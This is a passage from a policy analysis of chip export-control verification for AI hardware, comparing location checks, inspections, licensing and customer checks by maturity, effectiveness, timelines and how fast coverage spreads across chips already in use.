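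BIS cannot easily hand over work that requires judgement. With location checks, its staff would have to investigate missing replies. With licensing, they would have to decide which owners to cut off and defend those decisions to foreign governments. Customer checks would bring in reports from sellers and cloud providers, some of which would be false. Avellar and Grunewald propose using AI language models to review routine documents, leaving the high-risk cases to BIS officers.

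Inspections need the most travel. If two officials spent three days on each of 500 foreign data centers a year, including the journey, the work would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs, and cost about $2.5 million before fares and hotels. BIS could afford this from a budget of $450 million, but it would also need people who can recognize a fake server and governments willing to let them in.

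Accredited private auditors could do some of these visits, but BIS would first have to write standards, approve auditors and find a way to check their work.

Avellar and Grunewald propose using location checks to decide where to send inspectors, which would save the inspectors time. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, CSET also considered location pings and physical inspections the most feasible combination. This approach works only if BIS acts on what it learns, but Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for 17 months after BIS agents visited.

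### Ratings of maturity and effectiveness

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods in 2026:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspections | Established | High |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return requests | Novel | High |
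| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High |
| Enhanced customer checks by exporters | Established | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud providers | Novel | Medium |

An "established" method is already in use for export controls or another kind of verification. "Relatively established" means that a similar method is in use but would need some changes, and "novel" means that nobody uses it for verification yet.

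The effectiveness ratings are based on how well each method would work against state-linked groups, companies that buy through shells, and brokers whose business is diverting chips. A "high" rating means that all three would find the method hard to evade. A sophisticated group could get around a "medium" method, and a group with moderate resources could defeat a "low" one on its own.

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, without testing. They assessed cost by weighing the direct expense, the burden on companies and the difficulty for BIS, without using a formal model. The "high" rating for location checks looks generous, because they describe how an attacker could use private fibre or take over a landmark. The label "novel" may soon be out of date, because Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring service.

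The table omits on-chip licensing and sealed hardware because Avellar and Grunewald chose only methods that could start within about a year. Ansari's readiness ratings cover both and place on-chip metering one step below software-based location checks.

Ansari rates customer checks for cloud computing as only "near-term", meaning they still need engineering but no basic research, while the table lists exporters' customer checks as "established". A single provider can already check its customers, but coordination between providers is unsolved, so a customer whom one provider rejects can go to several others.

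Maturity is also no guarantee of quality, as Findley and colleagues found with company-formation firms.

### Making the rule, building the mechanism, replacing the chips

How soon a method starts to work depends on how long the government takes to make a rule, how long engineers or auditors take to build what it requires, and how long the result takes to reach the chips already in use, known as the installed base.

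The time needed to put a rule into effect varies widely. BIS's November rule took effect immediately but gave existing data centers 90 days to get licences. The 2024 cloud proposal came three years after the executive order behind it and never became final. Had it become final, providers and their foreign resellers would have had another year to prepare, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to impose the act's first requirement.

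Location checks could be quick to build. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers he did not think the checks would take Nvidia much work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that companies have used low-cost location methods commercially for years.

Nvidia's progress supports the shorter estimates. By December 2025, Nvidia had demonstrated its location software privately but not released it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available five months later. This timeline shows how fast Nvidia can release monitoring software, but not how long it would take to build a location check that withstands a determined smuggler.

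| Method | Making the rule | Building the mechanism | Reaching chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by firmware | One year under the Chip Security Act | Perhaps six months | Owners must install an update, and some older chips may not support it |
| Licensing by firmware | The Act does not require it | About a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Owners must install an update that could later stop their chips |
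| New secure hardware | Later reviews under the Act might lead to it | 18 months to four years for on-chip metering | About four more years, unless engineers can add it to old chips |
| Customer verification | BIS's rule is already in force | Weeks or months for a provider to hire and train staff | No delay |
| Audits | BIS would have to set standards | About a year, including accreditation | No delay |

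Ansari's metering estimates come from CNAS. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one form of FlexHEG would take less than two years, and notes that physical inspections could start immediately if countries let inspectors in.

The delays can overlap. Nvidia built its software before any law required it, and BIS could accredit auditors while Commerce wrote its rule. An early start helps less with new hardware, because owners still have to buy the new chips.

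### How fast would coverage grow?

A simple example shows how much that wait matters. Suppose there are 100 chips in use today, the total grows by 50% a year, and owners retire 10% of the older chips each year. After one year there would be 150 chips, of which 90 would be old and 60 new. The share of new chips after *t* years is:

1 − (0.9 ÷ 1.5)ᵗ

Now suppose that every new chip comes with the location check, and that owners of half the older chips install it as a firmware update during the first year. Compare this with a feature that exists only in new chips:

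| Method | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update, plus all new chips | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| New chips only, feature ready today | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| New chips only, after three years of development | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The firmware update has its biggest advantage early on. After four years, the old chips would be a small part of the total, so a new feature that was ready today would cover almost as many chips as the update. A feature that needed three years of development would still be missing from most chips.

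These results depend more on growth than on retirement. If the total number of chips grew by only 20% a year, the new feature would reach 68% of chips after four years instead of 87%. If growth stayed at 50% but owners replaced only 0.45% of chips a year, the failure rate in the study Avellar and Grunewald cite, the feature would still reach 81%.

Counting chips also understates the share of computing power the feature would cover, because new chips are faster. If each new chip did twice as much work as an old one, the 40% of chips with the feature after one year would provide 57% of the computing power.

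Assuming that half the older chips get the update may be too optimistic. In December 2025, Nvidia was still studying whether its location feature could cover generations older than Blackwell, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). The Chip Security Act would not require owners abroad to update chips that stay where they are. If none of those owners did, the first two rows of the table would be the same.

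The chips without the update would also be the ones that matter most to BIS, because smugglers would not install it and might pay extra for older chips that never had it.
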